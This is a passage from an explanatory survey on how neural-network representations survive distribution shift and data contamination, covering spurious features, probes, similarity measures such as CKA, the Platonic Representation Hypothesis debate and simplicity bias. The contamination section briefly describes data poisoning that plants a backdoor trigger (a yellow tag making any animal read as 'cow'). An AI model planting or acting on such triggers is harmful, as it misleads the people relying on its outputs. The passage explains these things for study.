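# Robustness of learned representations under distribution shift and data contamination: what stays invariant and what does not

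## What it means for a feature to survive a change in the data

A neural network that recognises animals in photographs turns each picture into a series of long lists of numbers before it gives an answer. Those numbers hold information such as the picture's colours, outlines and kind of ground. Research on the robustness of learned representations studies what happens to this information when the data change, for instance because the photographs come from another country or because someone has mixed mislabelled pictures into the training set. Some of what a network has learned still works after such a change, and some does not. Statisticians, causal-inference researchers and people who study the insides of networks have all worked on the problem, but they do not all mean the same thing by a robust or invariant feature.

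*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand on sand. The network does well in training but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a paper on identifying animals in unfamiliar places, illustrates the same problem with real photographs of cows on alpine pasture and on a beach.

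### Representations, features and probes

The *representation* of a photograph at some layer of a network is the vector h of activations at that layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that a researcher can read from this vector, often along a single direction. Green ground, for example, might show up as a large value of w·h for some fixed vector w. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The looser definition suits questions about survival better, because under the strict one a property would stop being a feature once the network stopped using it, even if a researcher could still read it from h.

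Researchers usually read a feature with a linear *probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, collects h for a few thousand photographs with known labels, and fits a small classifier softmax(Wh + b) that predicts the property of interest from h. For a yes-or-no property such as "green ground", the classifier is equivalent to one direction and a threshold. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

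A linear probe measures how much information a layer holds in a form that a simple classifier can use, which can be less than the total information there. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality a later layer cannot hold more information about the animal in an image than an earlier one, and no layer can hold more than the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a printout of the bytes of the image file. The printout contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could read it fast enough to escape the lion. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. Its example is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object in a form that needs much further processing.

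Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe score of 87.8 means little without something to compare it with. For one such comparison, John Hewitt and Percy Liang fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. A low score is also ambiguous, since the property may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. And because a probe is itself trained on data, a probe for "cow" fitted to the same lopsided photographs may detect grass instead, as the network did.

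### How the data can change

Here X is a photograph, Y is its label and P(X,Y) is their joint distribution. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the P(X,Y) from which the training data are drawn and the P(X,Y) of the data on which the model or probe is later used. One can sort the possible shifts by factoring the joint distribution as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends the first factorization for predicting effects from causes and the second for predicting causes from effects.

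In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. If a farm buys a new camera, its pictures look different, but the correct label for any given picture does not change. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. This happens if more camels arrive at the farm but camels look the same as before. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines *concept shift* as a change in P(Y|X). This would happen if the farm began to label yaks as "cow", so that the same picture now had a different correct label.

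The cow on the beach does not fit any of these well. Let Z be the ground, either grass or sand. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) isolates the case in which P(Y) and P(X|Y,Z) stay fixed while the link between Y and Z changes. In this example, cows are as common as before and a cow on sand looks the same as before, but more of the cows are on sand.

A numerical example shows why this case causes confusion. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and in the training data 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. Then 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow. In a second country, only 10% of cows stand on grass and only 10% of camels on sand, so only 10% of the pictures with grass show a cow. If every photograph shows the animal clearly, P(Y|X) for the whole photograph is the same in both countries, and the change is a covariate shift.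 But for a classifier that uses only the ground, the relation between input and label has reversed.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the general form. Let φ be the function that turns a photograph into its representation. Then p(Y|z) = ∫ p(Y|x)p(x)dx / ∫ p(x)dx, where both integrals run over the inputs x that φ maps to the value z. This is an average of p(Y|x), weighted by how common each input is. If the weights change, the average can change even though p(Y|x) stays the same for every photograph. Only an invertible representation, which merges no inputs, is safe from this in general. Whether a relation is stable therefore depends on the representation as well as on the world, and a network that discards the animal's outline can turn a harmless shift in its inputs into a harmful one.

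When a photograph is so blurred that the animal is only a smudge, even an ideal observer would guess from the ground, so P(Y|X) does differ between the two countries. It is therefore not surprising that terms vary. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for networks that work on graphs, uses "concept shift" for data in which only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "sub-population shift" when the data are a mixture of groups and only the groups' proportions change. The cow example fits that description well, with four groups (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass, camel on sand) whose shares go from 45, 5, 5 and 45% to 5, 45, 45 and 5%. But in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), "subpopulation shift" means a change in P(Y), which is label shift.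 It is safer to check which distribution a paper holds fixed than to rely on its name for the shift.

### Environments and spurious features

Nobody can tell from a single set of photographs which correlations will last. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore assume that the data arrive in *environments*, batches collected under different conditions, such as one country or one year each. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on pasture, compared with 90% in another. Both correlations are strong, but the difference between them suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

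A *core feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment of interest. The animal's shape is the obvious candidate. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label weakens or reverses elsewhere. Grass may be a good feature if alpine farms are the only environment of interest, so calling it spurious amounts to predicting that someone will use the network in other places.

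Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), ignores these differences between environments. It pools all the data and minimizes the average error. If the two environments are the same size, cows and camels are equally common, and the camels stand on sand as often as the cows stand on grass, the rule "green means cow" is right on 85% of the pooled pictures. A network can do better by learning the shape as well, but the objective doesn't penalize it for also relying on the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling the data makes the problem worse. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers between the training and test sets, which erased the evidence of what stays constant from one writer to the next.

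The environments also make it possible to define a stable relation exactly. A representation Φ supports an *invariant predictor* if the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the expected label given Φ(X) = h is the same in every environment where h occurs. The ground fails this test because 80% of the green pictures show cows in one environment and 90% in the other. With invariant risk minimization, Arjovsky and colleagues try to train networks that pass the test.

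Researchers report several accuracies because an average can hide the failure. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data like the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data that differ from the training data. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The rule "green means cow" has an in-distribution accuracy of 85% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it gets every cow on sand wrong.

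### Contamination

*Contamination* is a fault in the training data itself. The statistician Peter Huber's standard model describes it as a mixture, P = (1−ε)P₀ + εQ. Each training example is drawn independently, from the clean distribution P₀ with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model, in which an adversary inspects the n examples and then replaces up to εn of them with anything. In Huber's model, the adversary can only add bad examples and must choose Q without seeing the good ones.

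Even under the milder model, some error remains no matter how much data is available. Diakonikolas and Kane consider estimating the mean of a Gaussian. If two Gaussians have means about ε apart, an adversary can choose a noise distribution for each that makes the two mixtures identical. No algorithm can then tell which Gaussian was the clean one, however many samples it has, so an error of order ε is unavoidable. A network's features are far more complicated than the mean of a Gaussian, but the same reasoning applies whenever two different clean distributions can produce the same mixture.

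The effect of Q depends heavily on where it comes from. Q may be unrelated data that nobody chose, such as pictures of tractors captioned "cow" that a web crawl picked up. Or an attacker may choose Q deliberately, for instance by adding photographs of camels with a yellow tag in the corner and the label "cow". A network trained on these could behave normally on ordinary pictures but label any animal pictured with a yellow tag as a cow. Planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, here the yellow tag, is called a *backdoor*.

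Leaked test items are a different problem, because they may be accurate. Here Q is the test set, and its presence in the training data makes the measurement unreliable. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one by having seen the answer key. *DCR* (2025), a method for quantifying such leaks, distinguishes exposure to the test inputs alone from exposure to the inputs with their answers. In a robustness study, if the beach photographs were already in the training set, a test on them will seem to show features surviving a shift that never took place. According to Angulo and colleagues, keeping the test private prevents only the most direct leaks. The training data may still include the questions' source documents, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to forecast, or thousands of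 problems built on the same template. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, which the mixture formula does not cover because the training data is not contaminated.

### Three senses of survival

Suppose the network is applied to data from a new country, and a researcher wants to know whether the feature "green ground" has survived. The researcher could be asking whether the ground can still be decoded from the activations, whether the ground still has the same relation to the label, or whether the network's output still depends on the ground. Each question requires a different test.

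To test whether a feature can still be decoded, the researcher runs a probe on the new photographs. If a probe fitted to the new data succeeds, the information is present. It is a stronger finding if the old probe succeeds without refitting, because the information then also lies along the same direction as before.

Comparing how often green ground appears with the label "cow" in each environment shows whether the feature's relation to the label has changed. If the photographs are annotated for green ground, this comparison doesn't require examining the network's internals.

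Showing that a network depends on a feature requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher takes the probe's direction w, replaces each h by h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w so that nothing remains along w, and checks whether the network's answers change. A change suggests that the network relied on the feature, provided the removal did not damage other features. If the answers stay the same, that is weaker evidence that the network did not rely on the feature, since it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Activation patching inserts a feature instead of removing it. For example, the researcher takes the component along w from the activations for a picture with grass, inserts it into the activations for a camel on sand, and checks whether the answer moves towards "cow".

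Philosophers and neuroscientists drew the same distinctions before machine learning researchers did. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that an internal state carries from information that is useful, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. For example, a rat's brain might register the texture of a maze wall in full detail even though the texture has nothing to do with where the food is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make distinguishing represented from used information one of their principles for drawing conclusions about networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, likewise ask separately which features a model uses and which irrelevant ones it represents.

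The cow example shows that each kind of survival can occur alone. Suppose a network classifies by shape, in a country where cows and camels both stand on grass and sand. A probe can still read the ground from the network's activations, but the ground no longer predicts the animal, and removing its direction doesn't change the answers. A feature's relation to the label can also survive alone. The hump marks a camel in every country, but a network that learned to classify by the ground may keep no trace of the hump in its last layer, in which case no probe can find it there and no answer depends on it. Finally, the network can still depend on a direction when the other two kinds of survival fail. Suppose the farm switches to infrared cameras, which render grass and sand as the same grey, in a country where the ground doesn't predict the animal. No probe can recover the ground from these pictures,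 but the direction that used to carry it still feeds the final layer, so whatever now varies along that direction, perhaps the brightness of the sky, will push the answer towards "cow" or "camel".

Mixed cases probably matter most in practice. On the beach, the network represents the ground and relies on it, but the ground no longer predicts the label. Conversely, a network can represent a core feature that reliably predicts the label but not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example, adapted here to cows and camels. Let Z be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let the network's last internal state equal Z, so that a probe can identify the animal perfectly. The network gives "camel" a score of 0 and "cow" a score of Z − 2, which is −1 for a cow and −2 for a camel, so it always answers "camel". The "cow" score still identifies the animal,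 so the scores depend on the feature but the final answer does not. Anyone testing for dependence therefore has to decide whether to count the scores or the final answer as the output.

The same questions arise when the data stay fixed and the network changes, after further training on a new task or after a second training run from a different random initialization. The relation between feature and label does not change, because it is a property of the data. Decoding becomes harder to define, because two runs can assign entirely different roles to their neurons, as Alain and Bengio note. The old direction w may therefore be meaningless in the new network, even if that network holds the same information.

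## Measuring whether two models represent data in the same way

Two training runs can store the same information in neurons that do not correspond, so comparing the networks neuron by neuron reveals little. Comparing how each network arranges the same set of inputs is more useful. For example, two networks represent three pictures similarly if both place a cow on sand close to a cow on grass and far from a camel. Centered kernel alignment and neighbour overlap both compare arrangements in this way. Model stitching instead joins part of one network to part of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

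### Centered kernel alignment

A standard measure is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. The researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the activation vectors from a layer of one network, and let Y be the same for a layer of the other, which may have a different width. After subtracting the mean of each column, the researcher forms XXᵀ, a table with one inner product for every pair of inputs. An entry is large if the network represents the two inputs as similar. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each read as one long vector:

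CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Permuting the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole activation space, or multiplying all activations by a constant does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that is sensitive to stretching, because one that is not would give the same score to every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of inputs. As a check, they trained ten networks from different initializations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used each index to find the matching layer in another network. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, and at most 15.1% of the time with variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method. Using CKA, they also found that networks trained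 on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class CIFAR-100 have similar early layers but less similar late ones.

A drawback of CKA is that directions with high variance dominate the score. Suppose one network has a neuron for the animal's shape and a neuron for the ground, the two are uncorrelated across the test pictures, and the shape neuron varies three times as widely. A second network has only the shape neuron. Their CKA is 0.99, even though the second network does not represent the ground. Now give the second network both neurons, but let the ground neuron vary three times as widely as the shape neuron. The two networks now hold the same information, and a linear probe could read either feature from either network, but their CKA is only 0.22. A CKA score therefore does not reliably show whether a particular feature is present in both networks.

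### Neighbour overlap

To compute neighbour overlap, the researcher lists the k nearest other inputs of each input in each network, finds what fraction of the two lists coincides, and averages over the inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure with k = 10. The inputs only have to come in pairs, so it can compare a vision model's representation of a photograph with a language model's representation of the caption. (CKA can do this too.)

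This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order, and everything beyond the kth neighbour. Two networks could give every cow the same k nearest neighbours even if one places cows as a group near tractors and the other places them near antelopes.

### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it further. Stitching connects the first layers of a trained network B to the last layers of another trained network A through a single new linear layer. Only the new layer is trained, on a task such as image classification. The *stitching penalty* is the error of the combined network minus the error of A alone.

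A sufficiently powerful joining layer could learn the task by itself, which would make the test worthless. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues also stitched the first layers of an untrained network to a trained one. Accuracy fell sharply, especially when they joined the networks at a late layer. Stitching together trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their initialization lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, even though CKA was close to 0 for some of the same comparisons. Unlike CKA, stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. For example, first layers trained on more data sometimes improved the network they were stitched to.

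Stitching is not affected by information the task does not require. If someone adds 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer, CKA falls, but the joining layer can discard them. Bansal and colleagues call such useless coordinates spurious features. Grass in the cow photographs is spurious in a different sense, and stitching doesn't filter it out because it is useful on the training data. Suppose A classifies by shape alone, B has kept only the ground, and 90% of the animals in the stitching data stand on their usual ground. The joining layer can map B's "grass" onto A's "cow shape", and the combined network will be right on 90% of the pictures. The penalty is only ten points even though A and B have no feature in common.

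### What unrelated networks score

A similarity score means little unless we know what score unrelated networks would get. For neighbour overlap with 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours per list, that baseline is about 1%, however wide the networks are. Each input has 999 possible neighbours, so if two networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one list has a 10/999 chance of being in the other.

The chance level of CKA depends on the representations being compared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs as √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension of a representation is (tr K)²/‖K‖², where K is the centred matrix XXᵀ. It equals the number of directions in which the activations vary if they vary equally in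 all of them, and it is smaller if a few directions dominate.

If the layers of two unrelated networks each contain 4,096 independent random numbers per input, their CKA on 1,000 inputs will be about 0.80, because each layer has an effective dimension of about 800. At a width of 100, it would be about 0.09. Activations in real networks usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this chance level to 0.05 when the effective dimension is 50. Still, using plain CKA to compare a narrow network with a wide one risks mistaking a difference in dimension for a difference in similarity.

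Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder and describe a second problem, the depth confounder. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons. Even if all the scores were due to chance, the highest would be above the average, and deeper models produce more scores to choose from.

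### Do better models converge?

These details matter because of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues propose that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different architectures, objectives and kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to data such as photographs and captions.

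Part of the evidence comes from 78 vision models, which Huh and colleagues tested on 19 classification tasks and grouped by how many tasks they could solve. They then measured neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved many tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied more. The set included some very weak models, among them one untrained network and several trained only on synthetic images.

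Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, though part of the gap comes from reporting the best pair of layers. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend.

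They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models can get closer to whatever the best representation is, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A network f that learns to tell which observations occur together will end up with

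⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Since images and texts both correspond one-to-one with events in this world, both kinds of network learn the same table of inner products. Real captions leave out most of the picture, and Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose with more detailed captions.

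### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues reran the comparison with a correction for chance. They keep the inputs of one model in order and shuffle those of the other, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recompute the score. They do this 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold τ. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. If the original score was a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again, so that the threshold accounts for the increase in chance scores from picking the highest of many.

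Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, raw CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which also depends on the whole arrangement of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are near which. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, since networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours.

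Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, every object has a small set of attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of attribute vectors plus noise. Two objects with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any good network, but each network weights the attributes differently, so distances vary. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The models often agreed better when inputs were compared by which entries were active, and how strongly, than when they were compared by the activations themselves. This result fits the account, and the comparison does not require the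 autoencoders to learn the same dictionary. If noise comes from having too few examples, agreement should be lower for rare inputs, and they found that language models and text-embedding models do agree less about rare words. Agreement measured on common inputs may therefore overstate agreement on the unusual ones that a distribution shift brings in.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two respects at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, whereas neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. They add a third measure, the overlap between minimum spanning trees, which is global but ignores the lengths of the links. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap also rose with model capability after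 calibration, and the trend flattened as they required closer agreement on distances. On this evidence, whether a measure shows convergence depends more on whether it compares distances than on whether it is local or global.

Shi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that spanning trees add much, because every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. They also question the calibrated CKA result. The score is a maximum over layer pairs, so shuffling sets its threshold close to the highest chance level of any pair, even if a different pair produced the real maximum. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.05, which gives a calibrated score of 0.26. A larger model has a maximum of 0.40, but another of its layers has a very high effective dimension and raises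 the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated score is then 0.20, lower than the small model's.

Something similar happened in three of the four language model families that Shi and colleagues tested. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
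| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Calibration still prevents unrelated models from being judged similar, as a significance test should. It is much less clear whether the calibrated maximum can be used to rank models, so whether global structure converges remains open.

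The trends are fragile in other ways too. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for BLOOMZ at middle depth, both trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The overlap score also depends on the size of the test set. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together and two models are less likely to share them. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The lower raw score therefore does not mean that the models have nothing in common.

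Shi and colleagues explain the disagreements with a *Lattice Representation Hypothesis*. Tests of alignment vary in strength, so two models can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees. Training also affects which tests two runs will pass. In an experiment with linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs using only linear maps, runs without regularization never reached a CKA of 0.99 with each other in 48 pairs at any finite sample size. Runs with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reliably reached that level once they had enough data. The unregularized runs can solve the task equally well and differ only by a stretching of the activation space, as in the two-neuron example above.

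### Untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

Shuffling shows what score to expect from two unrelated models. But even untrained language models are related, because they process the same text through similar architectures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialized versions. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for the trained ones.

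All of these models have layers wider than 800 neurons, so the high chance level of plain CKA could explain some of this. Chance cannot easily explain the neighbour overlap, which was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435), because its chance level is below 1%. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less similar. This is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that trained networks had little similarity to untrained ones, since networks can be similar within each group but not across the two. Because untrained networks can already be similar to each other, a study of what models *learn* in common needs them as a baseline in addition to shuffled inputs.

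### Why agreement does not identify core features

Two networks that agree far more than chance and architecture would predict may still both be using a shortcut. Suppose both learn from the same photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and both come to represent only the ground. Their CKA is 1, each photograph has the same nearest neighbours in both, and one can stitch the networks together without losing accuracy, but both will misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

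The idealised result of Huh and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because its networks converge on how often things occur together in their data. If 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass, cows and grass occur together 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm in the formula is 0.59. In a country where those shares are swapped, it is −1.61. Two networks trained on data from the first country would agree perfectly with each other but be wrong about the second. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to amplify social bias less, but only in the sense of reflecting the bias in the data more accurately. They note that their argument covers models trained for many tasks, and that shortcuts may serve a special-purpose model well. Broad training data should weaken accidental correlations, but only those that differ from one source to another.

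Two networks can get a high score even when one uses a core feature and the other uses a spurious one. Suppose one network represents only the animal, as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the other represents only the ground, as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the first country, the correlation between the two representations is 0.8, so CKA, which for single neurons is the squared correlation, is 0.64. In the second country, the relation between ground and animal is reversed and the correlation is −0.8, but CKA is still 0.64.

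There is little direct evidence on how often large models share shortcuts. The closest is another result from Usama and Chang, who found that their 14 models had more similar representations on problems that at most 4 of them solved (CKA 0.897) than on problems that at least 10 solved (0.830). The two sets were similar in size, so their chance levels should differ little. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang attribute the general pattern to attention that spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem. This is a shared failure, but not necessarily a shared shortcut. They also trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be right, and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing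 the directions that the probes relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, so the models' answers depended little on even this limited shared information.

CKA and neighbour overlap do not use labels, so they cannot expose a shortcut that both networks share, whichever photographs are used. Two networks that represent only the ground have a CKA of 1 on any set of pictures in which the ground varies. Exposing the shortcut requires testing whether the networks correctly classify labelled pictures that break the correlation between animal and ground, such as cows on sand.

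## What a network learns when a spurious feature is available

A network that labels a cow on sand as a camel may never have learned what a cow looks like, or it may have learned the cow's shape but given more weight to the background. Fixing the first network requires new features, while adjusting the last layer could be enough to fix the second. Both cases occur, and which one applies to a given network depends on the strength of the spurious correlation and on how complex and noisy each feature is.

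### Why easy features come first

In 2020, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class, the digit is always a 0 and the photograph always shows a car. In the other, the digit is always a 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the predictions of every network Shah and colleagues trained depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped. Larger networks, regularization and ensembles did not help. Researchers call this preference for the simpler of two predictive features *simplicity bias*.

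The usual explanation is that gradient descent changes the weights only to the extent that errors remain. Once a network classifies an image confidently from the digit, that image contributes almost nothing to later updates, so little signal is left for learning the car. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points in a plane. When a straight line can't quite separate the two classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a line can separate them, it uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where more frequent features slow the learning of others.

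Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculate the slowdown in *Complexity Matters*. Let λ be the share of pictures in which the ground matches the animal, and suppose part of the network already predicts from the ground as well as possible, giving probability λ to the animal that usually stands there. With cross-entropy loss, each picture contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 1−λ for the matching pictures and λ for the others, so it averages 2λ(1−λ), compared with 1/2 without a spurious feature. The gradient for learning the animal's shape is therefore multiplied by 4λ(1−λ), which is 0.36 at a correlation of 90%, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%.

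In experiments on strings of +1s and −1s, each feature was the product of several entries and became harder to learn as the number of entries grew. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious correlation was 99%. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance.

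*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the same bias without gradients, by treating learning as compression. The best solution minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct its predictions. If the ground predicts the animal 90% of the time, correcting the labels takes 0.47 bits per picture. Suppose a rule based on the animals' shapes takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the rule based on the ground, but needs no corrections. The shape rule then gives the shorter total description above roughly 21,000 pictures. At a correlation of 99%, that threshold rises to about 124,000 pictures, and at 100% the ground rule always gives the shorter description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from one feature to the next in the same order as an ideal compressor. On this account, more data can sometimes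 do harm, because some complex features are spurious too, and a small dataset can keep a network from learning them.

The choice of optimizer also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which concentrates on the dominant feature, with Muon, which learns features at more even rates. On images of digits with a spurious pixel added, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, since the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. So simplicity bias is harmful only if the spurious feature is the simpler one.

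A feature that a network learns easily may be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary datasets contain many *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. In one test, the researchers altered pictures slightly so that a network would assign them a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. Only the non-robust features predicted these labels, yet the new network could classify ordinary pictures. Such features are not spurious in the sense used here, because they still predict the label on ordinary test data and fail under deliberate perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are useful in the way natural image features are, and *Adversarial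 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data.

### Waterbirds and last-layer retraining

*Waterbirds* is the standard dataset for testing whether a network has learned a core feature alongside a spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues made it in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the 240 mismatched images fall into two groups of 184 and 56.

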